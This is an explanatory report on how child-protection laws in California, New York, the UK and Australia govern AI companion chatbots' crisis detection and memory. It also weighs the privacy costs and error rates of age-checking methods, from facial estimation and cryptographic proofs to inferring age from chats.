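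This comes close to expressly permitting longitudinal detection, which no exemption in India's law clearly permits for a companion app. However, Adam's Law does not require a company to connect a child's remarks across several days, and the word "necessary" limits how it may do so. A company could more easily defend keeping a short-lived risk flag than keeping full transcripts of every child's chats in case one mattered later.

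The memory rules are looser for teenagers aged 16 and over. A company may store their old chats for them to reopen, if it doesn't use the chats to build lasting profiles. It may also turn memory on by default if it has effective safeguards, such as controls that stop the chatbot from recalling or extending earlier conversations on risky topics. The allowance for reopening old chats doesn't cover younger users, so a 15-year-old who returns to an old chat may be using the kind of memory that the law requires companies to turn off.

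Other default settings disable push notifications and limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day. The session limit reduces what session-level detection can find. A child whose distress emerges slowly may become harder to notice unless the company relies on the safety exception.

### What Adam's Law requires in a crisis

The crisis protocol must give a child timely support and a clear referral to a service such as a suicide hotline. If the company determines that there is "a credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must also notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct connection to 988 (the American crisis line) or an equivalent service, or do both. If no parent's account is linked, it must offer the direct connection.

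A company must not alert a parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child when it does send an alert. It must also warn children with linked accounts in advance that a parent may be told about signs of danger. To apply the exception for serious harm, a service needs some information about the child's home, which may be older than the message that triggers the alert. If a girl wrote last month that her father hits her, referring her to the crisis line is safer than alerting a parent, but a service that has deleted that remark can't take it into account.

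Alerting a parent also affects the child's privacy, because the company must then keep any record of a conversation that indicates serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years. It can't delete the child's account during that time. This duty depends on giving "notice", so a company that only connects the girl to the crisis line probably doesn't have to keep the records. The duty also applies when the company knows that a child has died or seriously harmed herself in connection with the conversations. In that case it must notify a parent if practicable, and this provision has no exception for a parent who might hurt her.

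The law also bars a company from selling personal information gathered from a child through the chatbot or using it to target advertising. The company may use or share the information only as necessary to provide or maintain a service the child requested, protect safety and security, obey the law or defend legal claims. These permitted uses clearly include self-harm detection. It is less clear whether they include training a new model, which a company might argue "maintains" the service.

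The way Adam's Law is enforced may push companies towards more detection. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Under Adam's Law, children who suffer actual harm can also sue over a failed crisis protocol or an unlawful memory setting, but not over a breach of the limits on secondary use. A company therefore risks a lawsuit from the family if it misses a suicidal child, but mainly risks action by a prosecutor if it reuses her risk score for marketing.

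### New York's twelve-hour limit

New York's companion law, in force since 5 November 2025, requires services to detect suicidal ideation or self-harm and refer users to crisis services (*Nationwide Wave Ahead*, a note by the law firm AGG). The law protects users of every age. WSHU (2025), a public radio station, reports that fines will help fund suicide prevention.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second chatbot law, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), on 28 October 2026. It leaves the 2025 law in place and forbids companies to provide minors with twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature. These include claims to be human or to have feelings, flattery, sexual content, encouragement of self-harm and encouragement to keep the chats secret. The law covers almost any chatbot that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", with exceptions for customer service, narrow tools and internal business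 use.

One of the twelve features is memory. A chatbot may not use information about a minor's health, well-being or personal matters if it acquired that information from the minor "more than twelve hours previously or in any previous user session". The law doesn't define a session. If closing the app ends one, a service could be barred from using a remark a few minutes after the minor made it. Even if reopening an old chat continued the same session, the service could use the remark for only twelve hours.

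This limits use rather than storage, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*. At the signing, Hochul described the law more broadly, saying chatbots would no longer be allowed to "keep" sensitive information about a minor's health (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The difference matters after an emergency, because a company may still hold a record that it was not free to use beforehand.

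The bill that Hochul signed has no safety exception to the memory rule. Brinsa repeats an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and returns the next day to ask about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. The rule may prevent the chatbot from using the earlier remark to warn the child. It may also prevent a service from building a risk score from several days of chats.

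A company could argue that the rule doesn't apply to safety classifiers. The list of unsafe features also includes "any other design feature that simulates companionship", which suggests that the memory rule is aimed at chatbots that act like friends. A classifier that runs in the background and shows the user nothing from earlier conversations does not simulate companionship.

The opposing argument is more literal and probably stronger. Most items on the list concern what a chatbot generates, but the memory rule applies whenever a feature "uses" the information. A classifier that reads Monday's remark during Thursday's chat uses it, whether or not the girl sees any effect. The company can't use the 2025 law as a defense, because a service can comply with both laws by checking each conversation separately. Running the classifier after the chat ends might fall outside the rule, which covers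 use "during" an interaction, but building a product on that reading would be risky and would delay help.

The rule could still change before it affects many children. New York governors can agree on amendments with the legislature after signing a bill (MultiState, *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*, 2026). The bill sets a start date of 1 January 2027, as does Levy's report, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). But Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) found one news report giving 1 June, and notes that the governor's approval memo may alter the terms. California's definition shows that an amendment could add the missing exception in a single sentence.

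Another of the twelve bans covers unprompted questions about a user's emotions that go beyond a direct response to what she wrote. If a girl writes that she feels hopeless, asking whether she is thinking of hurting herself is probably a direct response, but asking her the next morning how she feels probably isn't. Even a supportive reply needs care, because the Future of Privacy Forum suggests that telling a child "I'm proud of you" for confiding could count as flattery. Justine Gluck, an analyst there, told LaCasse that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and forbidden behaviour begins.

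### New York's age checks

Before offering a user any of these features, a company must use an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. All other users get the restricted version. As in California, a company can avoid checking ages by giving all users the protections for children.

Until the attorney general's rules are in force, the law sets temporary standards for checking users' ages. The method must reasonably guard against evasion and keep little information. A company can accept a user's word that she is a minor, but it needs more than her word to treat her as an adult. The company must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the company.

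The company may use the information it collects to determine a user's age only for that purpose. It must delete that information, including any identity document or face scan, immediately after the attempt unless another law requires the company to keep it. LaCasse describes this as deleting all age data, but the company can probably keep the result, "adult" or "minor", since it would otherwise have to check the same person again at every visit.

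### One child, two states

Suppose a 15-year-old writes on Monday that nothing will ever get better. On Thursday, in a new chat, she writes that she plans to kill herself and has chosen the day. The table shows what a companion service may remember and must do once both states' new laws are in force, assuming neither is amended.

| Stage | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: hopelessness | Must refer her to a crisis service if her words express suicidal thoughts | The same, under the 2025 law |
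| Tuesday and Wednesday | May keep the remark if necessary for her safety; may not use it to make the companion seem closer unless a parent turns memory on | May store the remark, subject to the state's data protection law; may not use it after twelve hours or in a new session |
| Thursday: a plan | Must refer her, and must alert a linked parent or connect her directly to a crisis line | Must refer her; neither law requires an alert to her parents |
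| Thursday: using Monday's remark | Allowed if necessary for her safety | Probably forbidden |
| Afterwards | Must keep the relevant conversations for three years if it alerted a parent | No equivalent duty in either chatbot law |

Monday's remark is ambiguous. Hopelessness can be a warning sign, but teenagers also sound hopeless after a bad exam. The duty to refer applies to suicidal thoughts or self-harm, which she may not have meant, but a cautious service would show her a helpline anyway.

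Thursday's message is alarming on its own, so the memory rule does little harm here. A New York service can recognise the danger from the plan and refer her without knowing what she wrote on Monday. In California, Monday's remark might help the company decide that the threat is credible, but a stated plan with a date should be enough by itself.

The states differ more when Thursday's message is also ambiguous. If she had asked only who would look after her dog, a California service could connect the question to the hopelessness she expressed on Monday and ask whether she was safe, but a New York service would probably have to assess the question without considering her earlier messages.

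A company that operates nationwide can't easily satisfy every state with one design. Using Monday's remark would help it escalate repeated warnings in Oregon but might break the law in New York. The company could turn the history off only for New Yorkers, but New York's law depends on where the user physically is, so the company would need to know a child's location to decide how much of her history it may use.

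### The UK and Australia

British and Australian rules focus on what children see, while the American laws also require services to respond to what users write. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers search services and services where users can encounter content from other users. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, said in November 2024 that this includes sites where people create chatbots for others to use, and chatbots that search several websites. A private companion chatbot that neither shares content between users nor searches several websites may fall outside these rules. The Act has separate rules for services that publish their own pornography, but they exclude text-only content, so they would not cover an explicit written conversation.

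Services that fall within the Act and are likely to attract children must protect them from pornography and from content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. They must also deal with illegal content, including messages from adults who groom children. These duties don't require services to detect that a child is suicidal, because a child's message telling a chatbot that nothing will get better is not illegal and doesn't encourage anyone else to attempt suicide.

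The British government announced in February 2026 that it would extend the illegal-content duties to all chatbots. Whether these duties apply to a private companion depends on how much of that change is in force. Even a full extension would mainly require companies to control illegal material, such as a reply that encourages a child to kill herself. Checking the chatbot's replies could catch much of that material.

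Australia covers companion chatbots more directly, through industry codes that eSafety registered in September 2025 and that took effect for these services in March 2026. Services that could produce sexually explicit material, or material promoting suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, must keep it from children, which may mean checking users' ages. Companies that break the codes risk penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Like the British Act, the codes put more pressure on companies to check users' ages and the chatbot's replies than to track a child's moods over time.

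### Bills in Congress

The United States has no federal equivalent of the state companion laws. An August 2026 version of Gluck and Fryc's legislation tracker listed two Senate bills that had passed committee, Senator Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act (S 4199) and Senator Ted Cruz's CHATBOT Act (S 4407). Representative Brett Guthrie's KIDS Act (HR 7757) had cleared at least a committee in the House. None of the three seems to have become law. Levy reported in late October that Congress was doing little to regulate AI and that President Trump had warned states not to regulate it themselves.

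States have continued regardless. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states that year. Depending on how Congress words it, a federal law could replace some state rules with a single standard or leave states free to go further. Adam's Law already provides for a conflict by not requiring companies to do anything that would violate federal law.

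## How can a service check age without collecting more than it needs?

A company that gives every user the child settings, as California and New York allow, has to check the ages only of adults who want the adult settings. A company that bans children altogether, or that wants different settings for a 12-year-old and a 16-year-old, has to collect something from everyone.

How much data a service collects depends on the method it uses to check age. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the European Commission's guidelines under the Digital Services Act judge a method by its accuracy, its reliability in everyday conditions, its resistance to evasion, its intrusiveness and whether it excludes people. If several methods work about equally well, a platform should choose the least intrusive.

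| Method | What it collects | Who sees it | What remains | How it fails | Whom it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A birth date or a ticked box | The service | The stated age | The child lies | Almost nobody |
| Identity document | Name, birth date, photo, document number, often a selfie | The service or a checking company | Anything from "adult" to a full copy | The child uses someone else's document | People without documents |
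| Facial estimation | A photo or short video | A checking company, or nobody if it runs on the phone | Usually just the result | The estimate is wrong, most often near the threshold | Adults who look young; people who refuse a face scan |
| Parent's confirmation | The parent's details and the link to the child | The service or a consent company | A record of the family link | Someone poses as the parent, or the parent gives a false age | Children with no parent they can safely ask |
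| Age signal | An age entered when someone sets up the device | The operating-system company; apps see only a range | The age on the account, the range in each app | The age was wrong, or several people share the device | People on browsers or unsupported devices |
| Cryptographic proof | A document or an existing official or bank record, once | The issuer; the service sees only "over 18" | A credential on the phone | An adult lends the phone | People without documents or a suitable phone |

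### Typed ages and identity documents

Self-declaration collects the least data, but it stops only children who answer honestly. British guidance rejects it for pornography sites. A service can still rely on it when a user says she is 13, because that answer gets her fewer features and she has little reason to lie.

An identity document is much stronger evidence of age. The user photographs a passport or driving licence, and a checking company reads the birth date and compares a selfie with the photo on the document. The service needs to know only whether the user is over 18, but the document also shows a name and document number, which are what a thief would want. Checks through a payment card or a mobile network reveal less, and Lueks and colleagues note that the British guidance also accepts them.

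A breach that the chat platform Discord disclosed in October 2025 shows the risk of keeping identity documents. Discord said an attacker had reached data held by an outside customer-support provider and may have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which users had sent in to appeal decisions about their age. We can't tell from one breach how often companies lose such files, but a provider that deleted each image as soon as it settled the appeal would have had far fewer to lose. The breach also shows that a company can promise to delete everything from its main age check and still accumulate identity documents through appeals.

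A company needs some record to show a regulator that it checked users' ages, but the date, method and result should be enough. Most vendors of facial age estimation in Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial kept only a coded transaction record, according to *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025), the volume on age estimation by the Age Check Certification Scheme, the British testing firm that ran the trial. However, *Private, effective age verification is possible*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, quotes a preliminary finding from the trial that some providers were building tools to let regulators, police or coroners retrace a person's age checks. A coroner investigating a child's death might have good reason to want that record, but the provider would have to keep one for every user in case a coroner asked.

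### Estimating age from a face

Facial age estimation needs no name or document. The user takes a selfie, and a model trained on faces of known age estimates their age. The service compares the estimate with a threshold, and the software deletes the picture. Face recognition is a different technique, which compares two pictures to identify someone. Two vendors in the Australian trial ran the model on the user's device, so the picture didn't have to leave it.

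Age estimates are often wrong by two or three years, so the service's choice of threshold matters a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that estimates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the true age, with a standard deviation of 2.5 years.

- A 16-year-old passes a threshold of 18 if the model overestimates by at least two years. That is 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8 standard deviations, which happens about 21% of the time.
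- If the service raises the threshold to 21, the model has to overestimate by five years, or two standard deviations. That happens about 2% of the time.
- But a 19-year-old now passes only if the model overestimates by two years, so about 79% of 19-year-olds need a second check.

The second check is often an identity document. To protect 16-year-olds, a service that sets a cautious threshold therefore ends up collecting passports from 19-year-olds too, which creates more files like the ones Discord's provider held.

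The largest public tests of age-estimation software come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on about 11 million photos from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. An August 2025 update has results for 33 algorithms. For people aged 18 to 24 in the immigration-office photos, the average error ranged from 2.2 years for the best algorithm to 5.9 for the worst. The bell curve in the example has an average error of 2.0 years, slightly lower than the best algorithm's. Most algorithms did worse on webcam photos from the border, which are probably more like a teenager's selfie than posed office photos are.

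NIST also tests a rule called Challenge-25, which requires another check for anyone who appears younger than 25. Regula's algorithm, one of the best, wrongly passed 0.1% of 14-year-olds and 2.4% of 17-year-olds. The latest of Yoti's three algorithms passed 1% and 6.7%, and the weakest algorithm in the test passed 25% and 52%.

A stricter threshold wrongly passes fewer minors but sends more adults to a second check. Raising it from 22 to 31 cut the share of under-18s whom Regula's algorithm wrongly passed from about 2% to 0.1%, in a calculation that gave more weight to older teenagers. It also raised the share of adults needing a second check from 7% to 26%. The adult figures give equal weight to every age from 18 to 71. If a companion's adult users are mostly in their twenties, far more than a quarter of them would need the second check.

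Newer results are harder to compare. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in May 2026 a Dermalog algorithm had the lowest false-pass rate under Challenge-25, at 1.7%. Several algorithms had scored below 1% in 2025, so the 2025 and 2026 figures probably rest on different photos or weightings. *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (Singal, September 2026) reports that the rankings still shift with the weight given to each age, the demographic group, the image resolution and the threshold. A vendor's claim to be "top-ranked by NIST" means little unless the vendor also gives those details.

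### What the Australian trial found

The Australian trial tested younger ages, which matter more for companions, and its results are much less encouraging. It ran roughly 28,000 facial tests on products from 13 vendors, mostly with school students. The best products had an average error of 1.3 to 1.5 years. The table shows how often the products classified users as old enough, with no safety margin added.

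| True age | Average error, years | Passed a 13+ check | Passed a 16+ check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 45% | 25% (all under-13s) |
| 12 | 2.6 | 63% | 25% (all under-13s) |
| 13 | 2.5 | 76% | 38% |
| 14 | 2.6 | 90% | 59% |
| 15 | 2.7 | 94% | 73% |
| 16 | 2.5 | 99% | 86% |
| 17 | 2.3 | 99% | 91% |

The first two columns of results cover seven vendors and the last covers six. The last column also leaves out two vendors whose products did consistently badly at that age, so the trial's full results were worse than the column shows. Nearly three-quarters of the 15-year-olds passed a 16+ check, but fewer than half would have passed if the errors had been symmetrical. Either the products tended to guess too old or the vendors had tuned them to avoid turning away eligible users.

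The Australian Government's ministerial statement, *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*, calls age assurance technology effective in protecting young people, but this is true of facial age estimation only with a wide margin around the age threshold. The Age Check Certification Scheme gives the example of an adults-only service that accepts anyone who appears to be 21 or over, refuses anyone who appears to be under 15, and sends everyone in between to a second check.

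A margin works less well when the minimum age is 13. Under the scheme, a 13+ service might admit only users who appear to be at least 16. That would keep out far more ten-year-olds, but it would also send most 13-year-olds to a second check, and many of them have no identity document to show. Facial estimation is therefore a poor way to sort children into the age bands that some laws use, though it is reasonable for recognising a 30-year-old.

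### Errors by sex and skin tone

Most of the algorithms in NIST's test wrongly passed girls more often than boys, although a few did worse with boys. Under Challenge-25, the same Yoti algorithm passed 5.6% of girls aged 14 to 17 and 0.8% of boys that age.

Hanaoka and colleagues compared people by region of birth, as a rough proxy for ethnicity, because they considered measuring skin tone from photos technically unreliable. One algorithm from Innovatrics passed about 17% of 17-year-old girls from East Africa but only 1.4% of those from East Asia. Such errors are worse than an inconvenience, because a girl whose age the software overestimates gets a companion meant for adults.

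The Australian trial recorded skin tone on a six-point scale from dermatology. The average error was 2.55 years for the two lightest types, 2.60 for the middle two and 3.01 for the two darkest, who made up only about a tenth of the sample. The scheme found this acceptable under the "four-fifths rule", a test from American employment law, which it interpreted as allowing differences of up to about a fifth. But an average error doesn't show whether the software guesses too old or too young, and the scheme reported more false passes among people with darker skin. Its main results included no comparable breakdown by sex, though it noted that some products were less accurate for female-presenting users near the age thresholds.

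*The Guardian* analysed the trial's data and found lower accuracy for people with Indigenous or south-east Asian backgrounds, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. The scheme had found no statistically significant disadvantage for First Nations users, but acknowledged that it had tested too few of them to be sure.

### A parent's confirmation

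A parent knows how old a child is, so asking a parent is attractive for 12- and 13-year-olds, whose ages are hard to judge from their faces. But the company then has to check the parent. A payment card or a document can show that someone is an adult but not that he is the child's father, so an older cousin could pass the same check. The Age Check Certification Scheme rates parental controls as giving low confidence about a user's age, compared with high confidence for government identification.

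Unlike the other methods, this one also creates a record linking a named adult to a child and to an AI companion. A teenager in foster care may have nobody who can confirm her age, and one who uses the companion to talk about a violent home may be too afraid to ask.

Under European law, a company that relies on consent to process a child's data may need a parent's consent. It can't know whether it does until it has established the user's age, which already involves processing the user's data. Lueks and colleagues describe this circular problem as unsolved.

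### The age stored on the phone

California's Digital Age Assurance Act tries to avoid asking the same question in every app. The legislature passed it in 2025, and it starts to apply in January 2027. Eichen and Leong describe how it works:

1. When someone sets up an account on a device, the operating system asks for the user's age.
2. The operating system converts the answer into one of four ranges: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
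3. When the user downloads and opens an app, the app's developer must request this range from the operating system or the app store.
4. From then on, the law treats the developer as knowing the user's age range.

Having the operating system give apps a user's age range is clearly more private than sending a passport to every app. The companion company doesn't get a birth date, and the operating-system company learns little that it doesn't already know about many of its customers. The main drawback is that every app learns which of its users are children, including apps whose developers have no good use for the information.

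Accuracy is the weak point, because the Act, as passed, doesn't require anyone to prove the age they enter. A father may set up a tablet with his own details and later give it to his 10-year-old. A 14-year-old may inherit her brother's phone with his account still on it, or set up her own and enter any age she likes. Some parents will enter a false age so that their child can use an app her friends have. If a family shares a device, no single age is right for everyone who uses it.

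The Act can also spread a mistake about a user's age across platforms. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), an official analysis of the bill that became Adam's Law, explains that the developer is deemed to know the user's age on every platform where it offers the app, even if it deliberately ignores the signal. If the father's tablet reports that the user is an adult, the ten-year-old could get adult settings on the companion's website as well, and the company could say that it had followed the law. However, the Act as passed requires a developer to rely on its own information when that information shows clearly and convincingly that the signal is wrong. A child who mentions her fifth-grade teacher may supply such information, but the company has to notice it.

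For companions used in a browser, where there is no age signal, the attorney general's proposed rules allow facial analysis, government identification and cryptographic methods. Colorado's draft rules would accept largely the same techniques, according to Eichen and Leong. So California would reject a birth date that a child types into a website but accept one that she typed into her phone a year earlier. The phone's birth date is also unverified, but it is somewhat more reliable, since a parent is more likely to be present at setup and a child can't easily change the answer each time an app refuses her.

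### Proving "over 18" and nothing else

A cryptographic proof lets a service confirm that a user is old enough without seeing the user's identity document, which a different company checks. The EU's age-verification app is the most developed public example. The European Commission released a first design in July 2025 for national governments to adapt, and it says a second version that October added passports and identity cards as ways to get a proof. The *EU Age Verification Blueprint*, the Commission's technical site for the project, lists seven countries piloting the app in 2026: France, Denmark, Greece, Italy, Spain, Cyprus and Ireland.

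Suppose a 24-year-old wants the adult version of a companion.

1. She scans her passport with the app and takes a video selfie, which the app compares with the passport photo. In the demonstration that Biometric Update's *Breaking down the European Commission's white label age verification app* describes, this comparison happens on the phone. She could also use a banking app that already knows her birth date, or go to a counter in person.
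2. An approved issuer sends her phone a credential, which is a short statement such as "over 18" with a digital signature. The issuer makes the signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with a matching public key. The issuer also checks that her copy of the app is genuine.
3. She opens the companion, which asks her phone for proof that she is over 18.
4. Her phone computes a proof of one claim, that it holds a credential saying "over 18" with a valid signature from an approved issuer. It sends the proof but keeps the credential and the signature to itself.
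5. The companion tests the proof using the issuer's public key and unlocks the adult settings. The next time she needs a proof, her phone computes a new one that nobody can match to the first.

Step 4 uses a zero-knowledge proof. The proof convinces the checker whenever the claim is true, and someone without a valid credential has almost no chance of faking the proof. The checker learns only that the claim is true, and doesn't receive the user's name, birth date, or a serial number that would let it recognise them later.

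A token-based system is simpler than a zero-knowledge proof because the user's phone shows the service the signed credential itself. If the phone showed the same credential everywhere, two services could compare records and see that they had the same customer. The issuer therefore supplies a batch of tokens, and the phone uses each one only once. This stops services from using the tokens to recognise a shared customer, but an issuer that kept a list of whom it gave each token to could still identify the user if a companion company handed one over. A zero-knowledge proof prevents this because the company never receives the signature.

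This difference has been the main dispute about the EU app. *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns*, by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the specification only recommended zero-knowledge proofs. When the Commission declared the app ready in spring 2026, the iPhone version still used batches of single-use tokens. The August 2026 revision makes zero-knowledge proofs mandatory, which resolves most of the objection, but it keeps the plain credential as a fallback. How private the app is in practice will depend on how often phones and services use that fallback.

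Even with a perfect proof of age, the issuer, such as a bank or a government office, knows who asked for it and when. If it issues tokens in batches, it can also see how quickly a person comes back for more, which roughly indicates how often they use them. It shouldn't learn where they use them, as long as their phone doesn't contact the issuer each time they present a proof. Asking for a proof could be embarrassing if people needed one only for pornography, but it would reveal much less if they also needed one for chatbots and social networks.

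The proof also can't hide information the company already has. If the woman signed up with her work email and has spent three months telling the chatbot about her divorce, the company can probably identify her without her passport. The proof only keeps her passport from being added to that record.

EDRi's other objection, that the app excludes some people, still stands. They may have no identity document, lack a suitable smartphone or not want the software to scan their face. Facial age estimates can't easily solve this, because the Age Check Certification Scheme concluded that they are too uncertain to store as reusable credentials. The excluded people can't use a service that admits only adults. They can still use a companion that gives everyone the child settings, though they may resent it.

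None of these methods shows who is using the phone a week after the check. A credential proves that an adult enrolled on the device, but her 12-year-old son may know the passcode. For the most harmful content, such as hardcore pornography, Germany requires reliable identification at the start and secure authentication at every access. This makes it harder for a child to use an adult's access, but it also takes adults more effort each time. Lueks and colleagues point out that compulsory accounts may also conflict with a separate German rule that people should be able to use digital services anonymously or under a pseudonym where feasible. A companion could also detect the boy from what he writes, but it would then have to analyze everyone's messages for signs of their age.

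## Can a service infer age from chats without profiling everyone?

Age inference means predicting a user's age from how they use an account or what they write. It can find children whom a sign-up check misses, including those who gave a false age or are using a parent's account. But these children look like adults in the company's records, so the company has to analyse its adult users to find them.

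### How the prediction works

Take the ten-year-old who entered 1996 as her birth year. A typical system would handle her account roughly like this:

1. The company gathers signals about the account, such as its stated age, how long it has existed, when she uses it, what she talks about and perhaps how she writes. On paper she is 30, but she is never online during school hours and often asks about long division.
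2. A model turns these signals into a probability, such as 0.85 that she is under 18. The company has trained the model on accounts whose owners' ages it already knows.
3. If the probability is above a threshold, the company switches her to the child settings. It also has to choose a default for users whose scores fall in the middle.
4. A user who disagrees can appeal, usually with a selfie or an identity document.
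5. The company repeats the prediction as she keeps using the account.

Any single signal is weak evidence of a user's age. Primary-school teachers ask about long division, as children do, and many adults are offline during school hours. Combining signals over several weeks helps, but it requires the service to observe its users throughout that period.

### What companies have built

OpenAI began using age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) lists as signals the age of the account, the usual hours of use, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. A later OpenAI help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about. Neither page mentions writing style. OpenAI says it defaults to the safer version when it is unsure of someone's age.

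A user classified as a minor keeps the account but gets the teen version, which restricts content such as sexual roleplay and graphic violence. An adult can appeal by submitting a selfie or an identity document, such as a passport, to Persona, an identity-checking company that deletes it within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an estimated age and then stops predicting that user's age, so an adult can end the profiling by giving Persona the selfie or document. Users can also object by email.

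The system varies by country. OpenAI launched it later in the EU to meet regional requirements, and Persona may ask Italian users for both a selfie and a document.

Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, is for adults only, so wrongly flagging an adult as a minor does more harm. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* explains that the company disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor and restores them if the user passes an age check by Yoti. Anthropic learns only whether the user passed.

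In late October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November (Nolan, 2025), so it had to identify minors quickly. In the meantime, it judged age from the type of character a user chose, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. That choice can also reveal a user's sexual or romantic interests. When the ban began, the new age checks were available only in the United States (PiunikaWeb, 2025). Some adults were never asked to verify their age, probably because the system had already classified them as adults. It classified others as minors and gave them no way to submit an identity document, so they had to contact customer support.

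ABC News' *Social media companies are trying harder to know which users are kids* (2026) reports that Google estimates YouTube users' ages from their watch histories. Adults can prove their age to Google with a credit card or government identification, and some regions have other options. On Instagram, Meta estimates age from posts about birthdays and school, the posts people linger on, their friends and their login times. It also analyses photos for clues such as height and bone structure. A private companion usually has no friends list, so it must rely more on what users confide.

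### How often it is wrong

Companies publish few error rates. Sherwood News, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI's system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder applied this rate to roughly 100 million weekly users under 18, which would mean up to 12 million mistakes. Far fewer children may be in the adult version, because those who give their true age get the teen version automatically. Neither article says how often adults are classified as minors, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version who considered the appeal process an invasion of privacy.

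An outside test in autumn 2026 had worse results. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that testers sent about 1,000 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults. The testers mentioned starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, but ChatGPT never switched the accounts to the teen version. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* adds that the accounts stayed in the adult version even after testers wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

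This test can't be used to estimate how many real children the system misses. The testers were presumably adults, so their hours of use may have correctly suggested an adult. But when a user repeatedly says she is 13, a company should at least be unsure of her age, yet OpenAI's safer default did not take effect.

Research on predicting age from text helps explain why 18 is a difficult threshold. In *Effects of Age and Gender on Blogging* (2006), Schler, Koppel and colleagues sorted about 19,000 bloggers into three groups, aged 13–17, 23–27 and 33–47. Their model was right 76% of the time overall, and 87% of the time when separating only the two younger groups. But the study excluded everyone aged 18 to 22, the adults a chatbot company would most easily confuse with 17-year-olds. Nguyen, Gravel and colleagues (2013) predicted the ages of Dutch Twitter users with an average error of just under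 four years, too large to separate a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

Short texts give a model less evidence of age. Peersman, Daelemans and Van Vaerenbergh (2011) used chat messages of about a dozen words each from a Belgian social network. Their model separated under-16s from over-25s with nearly 90% accuracy, but it did worse when the adults were closer to 16. Modern language models may do better, but they still have to distinguish a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old classmate who writes about the same exams.

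The most detailed public targets come from Meta's August 2026 settlement with most American states over harm to children on Instagram and Facebook. EFF's *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens* (2026), by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, quotes the limits on how many minors Meta may classify as adults:

| Method and deadline | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 |
|---|---|---|
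| Commercially available methods, within one year | 3% | 10% |
| Meta's own methods, within one year | 7% | 14% |
| Meta's own methods, within two years | 5% | 10% |

The settlement calls these errors "false positives", although for child safety they are misses. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release* explains that the rates exclude children who deliberately get around the check. New York's social media rules, due to take effect in January 2027, also allow more errors for users near 18, with limits rising from 0.1% for children aged seven and under to 15% for 17-year-olds.

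EFF points out that the settlement sets no limit on how many adults Meta may classify as minors. A system that classified every user as a minor would therefore meet all the accuracy targets.

### An illustrative service with a million users

Suppose a service has one million users, 10% of them minors. Its system identifies 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. These accuracy figures are invented.

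| Actual age | Flagged as minors | Treated as adults |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 minors | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| 900,000 adults | 45,000 | 855,000 |

One flag in three is wrong. The 45,000 wrongly flagged adults must either accept the child settings or prove their age, and the 10,000 minors the system misses keep the adult version. If only 2% of users were minors, the same system would flag 18,000 minors and 49,000 adults, so nearly three flags in four would be wrong.

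Inference spares 855,000 adults an identity check, but only because the company has analysed the behaviour of all one million users, including every child.

### The circularity

Privacy law restricts the profiling of children, but a company that infers age from chats profiles every user, including children, before it knows which users are children.

A company can reduce the problem by predicting age only for users who say they are adults, which excludes children who give their true age. But children who lie about their age are still children under India's law, and they are the users the prediction is meant to find.

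A company can fairly argue that predicting age from a single message adds little, because it already processes the message to answer it. That argument is much weaker when the company combines weeks of topics and login times to infer something the user chose not to reveal.

In a New Mexico case against Meta, the judge concluded that COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, restricted him from ordering the company to track children passively or ask them for personal data, according to Knauth and Novak Jones of Reuters. The states that settled with Meta handled the same problem by agreeing not to sue under COPPA or similar state laws over data that Meta keeps solely to improve its detection and removal of under-13s, according to ComplexDiscovery. Meta's promise to build a model that predicts which users are under 13 depends on that agreement. The Federal Trade Commission, COPPA's main enforcer,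 did not sign it, and a companion company that built a similar model would not have the same protection.

### Profiling less

A company could stop predicting a user's age once it was confident that she was an adult, which would end the monitoring of many adults within weeks. But the first few chats may contain too little text for a reliable prediction, and a child may start using the account later. The Meta settlement instead requires the company to keep monitoring for signs that a user it classified as an adult is really a teenager.

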